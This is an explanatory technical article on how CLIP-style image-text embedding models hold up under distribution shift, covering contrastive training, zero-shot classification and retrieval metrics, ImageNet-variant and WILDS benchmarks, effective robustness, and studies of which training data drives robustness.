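# Robustness of CLIP-style embeddings under distribution shift: classification, retrieval, calibration and embedding arithmetic

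## What is a CLIP-style embedding, and what is distribution shift?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. A CLIP-style model computes embeddings for images and texts in the same space, so a program can estimate how well an image fits a description by comparing their embeddings. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, using the texts in place of hand-made labels.

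A CLIP-style model can sort pictures into categories that its developers never listed, or search a photo collection from a typed description. In both uses, some images will be unlike those in its training data. Distribution shift is the difference between the data used to train or fine-tune a model and the data used to test it. For example, there is a shift when a classifier fine-tuned on photographs of dogs is used to label pencil drawings of dogs.

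### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of dimensions. In CLIP the image encoder is either a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches. In a name such as ViT-B/16, B is the model's size and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. The model divides each encoder's output vector by its length, so the resulting embeddings all lie on a sphere of radius 1. The inner product of two embeddings then equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

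Training starts from a batch of N matching pairs. The model computes all N × N similarities between the images and the texts in the batch, and the training procedure adjusts both encoders to raise the N true ones and lower the rest. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image i, $v_i$ for the embedding of its text, and $\tau$ for a positive number called the temperature. The contrastive loss is then

$$
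L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_k/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_k\cdot v_i/\tau)}\right]
$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image i, among all N texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text i. A model that gave every pairing the same score would have a loss of ln N, about 10.4 for CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, and a perfect model's loss would approach zero.

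The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues learned it during training, starting from 0.07. Training became unstable when the multiplier 1/τ exceeded 100, so they capped it there, which keeps τ at 0.01 or above.

Adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch leaves both fractions unchanged. The loss therefore depends on how a true pair scores relative to the mismatched pairs it is compared with, and it can be low even when the true pair's cosine is well below 1, as long as the mismatched pairs score lower still. This allows a modality gap, in which image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions.

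### Classification and search from the same number

Zero-shot classification assigns an image to a class without using labelled examples. A user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose prompt embedding is most similar to the image embedding. This is a linear classifier whose weights are the text embeddings, so its quality depends on the wording of the prompts as well as on the image encoder. For example, the word "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has a class for each. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy from the "a photo of a" template alone and another 3.5 from averaging the embeddings of 80 templates. Their best CLIP model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the accuracy of the original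 ResNet-50, a widely used network that was trained on those images.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 to prompts for a dog, a fox and a chair. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 28, 25 and 22. Exponentiating these and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. A lead of 0.03 in cosine has become odds of twenty to one. (At the starting temperature of 0.07 the same similarities would give 48%, 31% and 20%.)

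A sketch of the same dog might have similarities of 0.25, 0.245 and 0.22. The probability of "dog" then falls to about 60%, and that of "fox" rises to 37%. The answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change, but the dog's lead in similarity over the fox has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.005, and a slightly stranger drawing could reverse it.

Retrieval uses the same similarity to rank images for a given caption, or captions for a given image. The temperature doesn't affect the ranking, because dividing every score by the same positive number keeps their order. The usual measure is Recall@k, the share of queries for which a correct item appears among the first k results. Researchers mostly report it for k = 1, 5 and 10 on two sets of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30k. *ELIP* (2025) gives their sizes as 5,000 test images with 25,010 captions for COCO and 1,000 images with 5,000 captions for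 Flickr30k.

The name "recall at k" is a little misleading. In classical information retrieval, recall is the fraction of all correct items that the search returns, but *STIR* (2023) points out that much of the literature on learned similarity reports a simple hit or miss instead. With five correct captions per image, classical recall at k = 1 could never exceed 20%. The two directions of search also differ in difficulty. Under the convention *FiCo-ITR* (2024) describes, a search from an image succeeds if it returns any one of that image's captions, whereas a search from a caption must return the one image it belongs to.

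That last rule makes Recall@k harsh on COCO, where many photographs resemble each other. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024), human raters reviewed the retrievals that the benchmark had marked as failures, and a majority of raters found the image appropriate in 70.2% of cases. A small difference in Recall@1 on COCO may therefore be weak evidence of which model searches better.

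### Three tests that papers confuse

Engineers who need high accuracy on one task usually train the model further. Plain fine-tuning continues training on labelled images from the target task without protecting the model's earlier abilities. Engineers commonly add a classification layer to the image encoder, train both, and leave the text encoder unchanged. Few-shot adaptation uses only a few labelled images per class, usually between 1 and 16, and many few-shot methods leave the encoders' weights unchanged and learn something small, such as a better prompt. Zero-shot CLIP is a strong baseline for these methods. On average over 20 datasets, it matched a linear classifier that Radford and colleagues had trained on CLIP's image features with four examples per class.

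After fine-tuning, a tester can measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the same classes in a new style or place, such as sketches of dogs for a model tuned on photographs of dogs. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on data like the tuning data. The tester can also measure other-task accuracy by using text prompts to classify images from classes absent from the fine-tuning data, such as aircraft types. Finally, the tester can evaluate the pre-trained model alone, before fine-tuning has raised or lowered its accuracy.

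The choice of test datasets greatly affects how much robustness a model appears to lose. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, applied plain fine-tuning to a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% to 81.3%. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet, from 58.7% to 54.9%, and by about 30 points on ten other datasets, from 66.0% to 35.7%. Either drop could be correctly reported as the loss of robustness. The change also varied among the ten datasets. Accuracy on flower species fell from 71.0% to 16.0%, but accuracy on cat and dog breeds, which overlap with ImageNet's many dog classes, fell only from 89.0% to 80.2%.

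Much of the confusion comes from the word "zero-shot". Radford and colleagues use it for any dataset the model was not trained on. Suzuki and colleagues use it for accuracy on other tasks after fine-tuning. *PERL* (2026), which presents a method for adapting CLIP with few trained parameters, uses it for out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on ImageNet's variants after training on ImageNet.

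The term "robustness" can also mislead. *TuringViT* (2026) compares recent encoders without fine-tuning and uses average accuracy over six test sets, including ImageNet itself, as its main robustness metric. That average can rise just because an encoder gets better at ordinary photographs. Effective robustness avoids this problem by counting only the out-of-distribution accuracy above what in-distribution accuracy predicts.

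For a CLIP model without fine-tuning, calling a dataset "in-distribution" is a convention. For example, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists ImageNet as the in-distribution set, although CLIP learned from web data, which may well include many sketches.

### The test sets

Most of this research concerns natural shifts, in which the test images are real pictures from a different source. A synthetic corruption instead applies a computed change, such as noise or blur, to existing test images. A deliberate attack alters an image, often too slightly to notice, to make a particular model fail. A model that is robust to one of these may not be robust to the others. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones weakly at best. In *The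 Geometry of Robustness* (2026), Chopra, Halbe and colleagues averaged the weights of a fine-tuned CLIP with the pre-trained ones, a common way to protect OOD accuracy, and the resulting model had 0% accuracy under attack.

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Five test sets borrow some or all of those classes:

- **ImageNet-V2** consists of 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could; ImageNet classifiers still lost 11 to 14 points on it.
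- **ImageNet-Sketch**, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected for *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
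- **ImageNet-A** has 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) kept for *Natural Adversarial Examples* because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong.
- **ObjectNet** has 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints chosen at random; Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, count 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's.

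These five sets are not fully independent, since ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for adversarial, but the team selected unaltered images that fooled a ResNet-50 filter. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 images, found 8,925 that fooled the filter, and kept 80. They estimate human accuracy on the finished set at roughly 90%. The set is hard partly because its images were chosen to fool ResNet-50, so a model that makes different mistakes has an advantage on it.

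The ImageNet-R paper also bears on the debate over synthetic tests. Training a ResNet-50 on computer-distorted images as well as clean ones cut its error on the renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. The paper presents this as clear evidence that such interventions can help with natural shifts.

The results of Suzuki and colleagues show how differently the five sets respond to the same plain fine-tuning.

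| Test set | Pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) | After plain fine-tuning on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 37.8 |
| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 53.3 |

Accuracy rose by 9 points on ImageNet-V2 and fell by about 12 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, differences that can't be seen in the modest drop in the OOD average. A high score in the table also doesn't mean that the shift is mild. The pre-trained model did better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but it had five times as many classes to choose from on ImageNet.

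Two more datasets, both from the *WILDS* (2020) benchmark collection, have their own training sets and shifts that occur in real use. In iWildCam, the task is to identify which of 182 animal species appears in a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports about 130,000 training photographs from 243 cameras and OOD test photographs from 48 others, with different backgrounds and lighting. The score is macro F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms for each species, then averages over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones. In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the task is to classify satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the OOD score is accuracy in the worst-scoring world region.

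Plain fine-tuning improved OOD results on both FMoW and iWildCam. Suzuki and colleagues found that worst-region accuracy on FMoW rose from 18.7% to 39.2%, while ID accuracy rose from 20.4% to 68.5%. Part of the resulting gap is an artefact, because the ID figure covers all regions together and the OOD figure covers only the worst one. iWildCam uses the same metric for ID and OOD data. Fine-tuning raised the score from 8.7 to 48.1 on the ID cameras and from 11.2 to 35.0 on new cameras. The score on new cameras roughly tripled, but it went from being higher than the ID score to being lower.

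## How is robustness to distribution shift measured?

After fine-tuning, CLIP's OOD accuracy on the wildlife cameras rose, but the gap between its accuracy on familiar and new cameras widened, so it became more robust by the first measure and less robust by the second. Research on CLIP mostly uses a third measure, effective robustness, which compares a model's OOD accuracy with that of ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. The comparison works only because ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy unusually well.

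### The accuracy trend line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* plotted the ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 78 classifiers against their ImageNet accuracy. The classifiers ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to the much more accurate EfficientNets, and all were trained on ImageNet's training set without any technique meant to improve robustness. Each did worse on ImageNet-V2, but the points lay almost exactly on a line, with an r² (the share of the variation that the line explains) of 1.00. The fit was nearly as good for ObjectNet, at 0.95, but looser, at 0.83, for a small set of YouTube frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. When a test set has only some of ImageNet's classes, the comparison uses only the ImageNet images from those classes.

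Older theory gave little reason to expect this. It bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two datasets, but within that bound, models with equal ID accuracy could still differ greatly on OOD data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models in *Accuracy on the Line* and found similar lines on many other shifts. The R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for 162 models on FMoW's satellite images. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Training on as little as 1% of the images, or stopping early, lowered both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

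Training on ten times as many photographs of the same kind raises both accuracies but keeps the model on the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) lists this as an important property of effective robustness. A model well above the line therefore probably differs from the baseline models in something other than the amount of data.

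Some shifts do not produce a single straight line like this. In Camelyon17, models decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the OOD slides come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy there had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On iWildCam, models pre-trained on ImageNet follow one line (R² = 0.88) and models trained from scratch follow another more loosely (R² = 0.54), so a model's height above the line depends on which line the researcher picks. On ImageNet-A the line bends, because the dataset was built from images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while among more accurate ones, OOD accuracy rises steeply with ID accuracy.

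### Effective and relative robustness

The line is straight only after a change of scale. A step from 90% to 95% accuracy removes half of the remaining errors, while a step from 50% to 55% removes a tenth. The logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), stretches the ends of the scale accordingly: the first step has a length of 0.75 and the second a length of 0.20. (Miller and colleagues use the probit, a similar transform based on the normal distribution.) Researchers fit a line to the baseline models on this scale, then convert its prediction back into an accuracy. For a model with ID accuracy x, the predicted OOD accuracy is

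$$
\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big)
$$

where w and b are the fitted slope and intercept, and expit is the inverse of the logit. The effective robustness ρ of a model f is its OOD accuracy minus this prediction. The relative robustness τ of a modified model f′ is its OOD accuracy minus that of the original model f.

$$
\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big),\qquad
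\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)
$$

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* recommends that a robustness method raise both effective and relative robustness. Its video tests, which score a model on its worst answer among about twenty neighbouring frames, show that a method can raise one while lowering the other. On one of these tests, models trained to resist adversarial attacks scored on average 6.7 points above the trend, but the ResNet-50s among them scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the standard ResNet-50. The training had reduced ID accuracy so much that the accuracy predicted by the trend fell further than the actual accuracy on the shifted frames.

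Fine-tuning tends to do the opposite, raising ID accuracy and with it the prediction. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| | ID accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Actual OOD accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76 | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| After fine-tuning | 82 | 57 | 60 | 3 |

Both predictions come from the same line, with w = 0.775 and b = −0.893. Effective robustness falls by 9 points, of which 2 come from the drop in OOD accuracy and 7 from the higher prediction. Relative robustness is −2 points. Someone who uses the model on sketches will notice only the 2-point drop in accuracy. The other 7 points mean that the fine-tuned model no longer stands out from ordinary classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy, which matters for understanding what fine-tuning does.

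A simpler measure divides OOD accuracy by ID accuracy. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) calculated this ratio and effective robustness for CLIP models with five image encoders. On both measures, zero-shot CLIP models ranked first, the same models fine-tuned on ImageNet second, and models trained only on ImageNet last. The last group typically kept less than half of their ImageNet accuracy on shifted data. The ratio needs no baseline models, but it rises with ID accuracy even for models that stay on the trend line. In the invented example, an ordinary model's ratio rises from 66% (50/76) to 70% (57/82) just because the model becomes more accurate.

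The ratio can also fall steeply with little change in OOD accuracy. When Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the ratio dropped from 86% to 68%, mostly because ImageNet accuracy rose by 13 points.

### The CLIP result of 2021

Before CLIP, accurate models were rarely far above the line. In the 2020 comparison, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on natural dataset shifts, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images was slightly below the line.

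Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on the five ImageNet variants and two sets of video frames. All of their CLIP models were far above the line. The gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the shifted sets was up to 75% smaller than for the ImageNet classifiers of the time. This result made CLIP the usual starting point for work on robustness, but it is weak evidence of how CLIP compares with later encoders.

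Some of the advantage came from CLIP's ability to classify images using new class names. To recognise a "person" in the YouTube frames, an ImageNet classifier must pool its predictions for a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver, whereas CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing prompts for each dataset's own classes added 5 points to average effective robustness, mostly through large gains on a few datasets.

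Radford and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, using ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, and almost all of the effective robustness disappeared. The change varied by dataset, with a clear gain on ImageNet-V2 and losses of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

### Is ImageNet the right reference?

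Treating ImageNet as in-distribution for a web-trained model is only a convention, and it can distort effective robustness. If the model scores low on ImageNet because its training data is somewhat different, its predicted OOD accuracy is also lower, which makes the model look more robust.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that changing the reference test could reverse which models ranked as more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image–text pairs, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. At equal ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models generally did better on ImageNet-V2. They also built a second reference test from held-out YFCC images, which they labelled automatically by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. At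 equal accuracy on that test, the ImageNet models mostly did better on ImageNet-V2.

Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both reference tests at once. If a model scores x on the first and y on the second, the prediction is

$$
\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big)
$$

so the trend line becomes a plane. Shi and colleagues fitted such planes to models trained on ImageNet, on web data, and on mixtures of the two. With ImageNet as the only reference, CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images and their texts, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points. With both references the average was zero. The plane also fitted far better. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98, which means that ImageNet accuracy alone had explained very little of the difference between these models.

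The team also tested off-the-shelf CLIP models that were not used in the fit. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. The plane does not explain all of the robustness, since an advantage of 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

None of this lowers CLIP's accuracy on sketches. A web-trained model still beats an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy on most of these tests, which is why Crabbé and colleagues keep ImageNet as their reference. They accept that the advantage disappears when YFCC is the reference, and limit their claim to shifts away from ImageNet. This is enough for an engineer choosing between two models, but not enough to show that CLIP's training method generalises better beyond its own data. Shi and colleagues provide stronger evidence on that question.

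They list some limits of their method. It requires knowledge of every model's training data, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training set is private. It also assumes that the two reference tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted test. A LAION test set may contain drawings, in which case controlling for accuracy on it removes part of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch is meant to measure.

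### Are the shifted tests still unfamiliar?

Web data may contain the styles that these tests treat as new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue this in *LAION-C* about ImageNet-C, a test set that adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression artefacts to ImageNet photographs. Such damage was rare in the training data of ImageNet classifiers, but the team easily found similar images in LAION by searching for the names of the corruptions. They suspect that high scores on older tests are partly due to similar images in the training data.

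Radford and colleagues had checked for a narrower problem, copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. They found no overlap for ObjectNet, whose images were released after the training data was assembled. This is good evidence that CLIP's accuracy doesn't come from memorising test images. It doesn't rule out that the model had seen thousands of other sketches of dogs, a possibility that experiments on filtered training data examine directly.

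CLIP's performance on handwritten digits supports the sceptics. Its training data contained almost nothing that looked like MNIST, a standard set of such digits, and zero-shot CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on it, less than a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation and mostly avoids it by learning from data so varied that few tests fall outside that data.

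### How recent encoders score

Encoders released in 2025 do much better on the variants than CLIP did. Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 10 billion images. Its main loss treats every image–text pairing as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas CLIP's has the model choose among all the texts in a batch. Meta's Perception Encoder (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept a CLIP-style loss and was trained on 5.4 billion image–text pairs, then on 22 million captioned videos.

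The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. The first row repeats Suzuki and colleagues' scores for the original CLIP, and the other rows come from Bolya and colleagues. B, L and G (or g) stand for increasing model size. The last column is the unweighted average accuracy on the five shifted sets, excluding ImageNet.

| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
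| CLIP B (2021) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| SigLIP 2 B | 78.2 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 91.7 | 55.0 | 73.6 | 72.1 |
| Perception Encoder B | 78.4 | 71.7 | 66.1 | 88.7 | 62.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| SigLIP 2 L | 83.1 | 77.4 | 75.5 | 95.7 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| Perception Encoder L | 83.5 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 84.0 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 85.0 | 79.8 | 77.4 | 96.6 | 90.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
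| Perception Encoder G | 85.4 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 | 86.8 |

The two largest encoders score higher on average on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. This reverses the gap that CLIP was famous for shrinking, but the reversal reflects the tests more than the models, because three of the five shifted sets have far fewer classes than ImageNet. The ObjectNet scores above, for example, use only the 113 classes that it shares with ImageNet. When Bolya and colleagues let the models choose among all 313 ObjectNet classes, the largest Perception Encoder's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 79.0%, and the smallest's from 71.9% to 58.3%.

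Two models can also have nearly the same average and still differ widely on individual test sets. The two B-sized encoders of 2025 are 0.1 points apart on the shifted average and 0.2 apart on ImageNet, but Perception Encoder leads by 7.4 points on ImageNet-A, while SigLIP 2 leads by about 3 on both sketches and renditions. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user expects difficult photographs or drawings. Their gains over the original CLIP differ in the same way. SigLIP 2 B gained 5 points on ImageNet-A and more than 20 on ImageNet-Sketch, while Perception Encoder B gained about 12 on ImageNet-A and 18 on ImageNet-Sketch.

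Newer papers tend to report accuracies or their average without a fitted trend. Bolya and colleagues, for example, report a "robustness" average that includes ImageNet itself. They kept the training data and compute roughly fixed while they improved the training procedure, and several changes raised this average more than ImageNet accuracy. Raising the image resolution at the end of training added 1.4 points to the average and 0.5 to ImageNet accuracy. They infer that better training techniques can improve robustness. That may be right, but OOD accuracy often rises faster than ID accuracy along an ordinary trend line too, so the comparison would need a baseline to show a gain in effective robustness.

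Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy can be compared without a fitted line, because any line would predict nearly the same OOD accuracy for both. Tschannen and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 L scores 82.5% on ImageNet and 83.0% on ObjectNet at its basic resolution, while DFN, an encoder of the same size class, scores 82.2% and 74.8%. Nearly all of the 8-point difference on ObjectNet is a difference in effective robustness relative to ImageNet. A likely reason is that DFN's developers selected its training data with a filtering network fine-tuned on ImageNet, which could raise ImageNet accuracy more than accuracy elsewhere. The same pattern appears at a larger size, where DFN leads MetaCLIP, another encoder trained on curated web data, by 2.9 points on ImageNet but ties with it on ObjectNet at 76.5%.

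Models trained on small datasets still score low in 2026. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) replaced CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks, which process a sequence step by step and need less memory for long inputs. They trained on about 12 million image-text pairs, starting from an image encoder already trained on ImageNet. Their best model averaged 35.2% over five variants, against 33.2% for the best transformer trained the same way.

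That average includes ImageNet-O, another ImageNet-based test, in place of ObjectNet. The substitution matters because one of the two Mamba models beat the best transformer by 9.7 points on ImageNet-O, but by only 2.6 on ImageNet-V2, and was slightly behind it on ImageNet-R, -A and -Sketch. These results are better evidence of an advantage on particular shifts than of a general one.

### Tests that still separate models

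The best encoders score above 96% on ImageNet-R and above 90% on ImageNet-A, so these sets now do little to distinguish strong models. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to be difficult even for web-trained models. It applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. For example, one rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers cut from other images. Models sort the distorted images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair.

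Across nine models pre-trained on LAION, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other OOD tests. Some of the spread on LAION-C may come from its range of difficulty, because the comparison covers all five distortion strengths, from nearly trivial to nearly impossible. LAION-C was also farther from LAION than ImageNet-C was in the feature space of a CLIP encoder, with a distance of about 70 compared with 40.

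A model may score poorly on distorted images because the distortion destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. Li and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning a large CLIP-trained encoder on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so the objects were still recognisable in most images. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people did better than every model on the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilds the image from bent vertical lines.

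LAION-C is useful for checking whether a model's robustness depends on having seen similar distortions in training. It can't replace tests on natural shifts, because performance on its synthetic distortions is a weak guide to performance on natural ones. Many of the models in the study were also fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their scores don't describe zero-shot CLIP.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 models on images with misleading content. They tested classification on photographs of objects with a wrong word attached, generated pictures of animals in odd situations, and ImageNet-A. The prompts for the animal pictures came from a search program that varied them over eight generations, keeping those that most often led to misclassified images. The original CLIP models classified 38% of these pictures correctly, choosing from ten animals. SigLIP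 2 did best in nearly every classification test.

The audit mixes natural shift with deliberate attack, since both the misleading labels and the searched prompts were chosen to make models fail. It also compares families of models that differ in size, data and loss, so it can't show which of these helped SigLIP 2. Its most informative result for natural shift comes from versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to withstand tiny malicious changes to pixels. They scored only 34% on ImageNet-A, below standard CLIP, despite comparable accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

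## Where does the robustness of pre-trained CLIP come from?

CLIP differed from the ImageNet classifiers of its time in the number and source of its training images, its use of text in place of labels, its contrastive loss and its written prompts. Any of these could explain its high accuracy on the ImageNet variants. Researchers have since trained many smaller CLIP models, changing one factor at a time, and most of their results suggest that the training images are responsible. Accuracy on drawings and paintings depends most on whether the training data contained such images.

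### Language, loss and size

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues compared training on text with training on labels, using the same images for both. ImageNet has no captions, but many of its photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team recovered the original title, description and tags for 463,622 training images to create a dataset called ImageNet-Captions. This text contains the class name for 94% of the images. They trained a ResNet-50 encoder on these images twice, once as part of a CLIP model that learned from the text and once as an ordinary classifier that learned from the labels.

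Caption-trained models and classifiers fell on roughly the same trend line on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Training on real captions did lower ImageNet accuracy, with the best caption-trained model reaching 31.5%, against 48.7% for the classifier. CLIP training on templates such as "a photo of a dog" reached 50.5%, so the drop probably came from noise in the captions and not from the contrastive loss.

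These models are weak. The best caption-trained one scored only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so low that it could hide a modest benefit from language. The team therefore gave the model a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the web images and removing almost all of the language. They started with an encoder trained on the Flickr pictures in YFCC-15M using SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same picture and uses no text. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the encoder on them as an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million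 pairs reached 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

The contrastive loss didn't explain the robustness either. Three image-only contrastive methods, pre-trained on ImageNet, showed little or no effective robustness. Prompt wording also failed to explain it. In over a hundred experiments, Fang and colleagues varied the templates, the class names and the number of synonyms, and padded the class names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's predictions with random guesses could have had the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set and so shrinks the gap between ID and OOD accuracy.

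The team ran no new experiment on dataset size, but ruled it out because more data of the same kind only moves a model along its trend line. Results from Crabbé and colleagues fit this view. CLIP models trained on web collections of 12 million to about 2 billion pairs all had effective robustness, while CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions had none.

Two papers from 2026 give more credit to the training method and the architecture. *AspectCLIP* (2026) adds a loss term to allow for the many valid descriptions of a single image, and reports higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -Sketch and -R than earlier methods. Its ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 35.5% to 36.8% for a linear classifier on the image features, so some of the gain may reflect the usual tendency for accuracy under shift to rise with ImageNet accuracy. Shabtay and colleagues argue that architecture can matter more than the amount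 of data, because their Mamba models, trained on 12 million pairs, beat a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on 167 times as many. But that result is only for ImageNet-O, so it is weak evidence for a general claim.

### Which images help with which shift?

Fang and colleagues showed that the training images matter, but compared only two sources. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (web images with their alt text), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock (stock photography) and WIT (from Wikipedia). They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 5 to 15 million pairs from each source, and varied the amount of data and the training time to get a separate trend line for each source.

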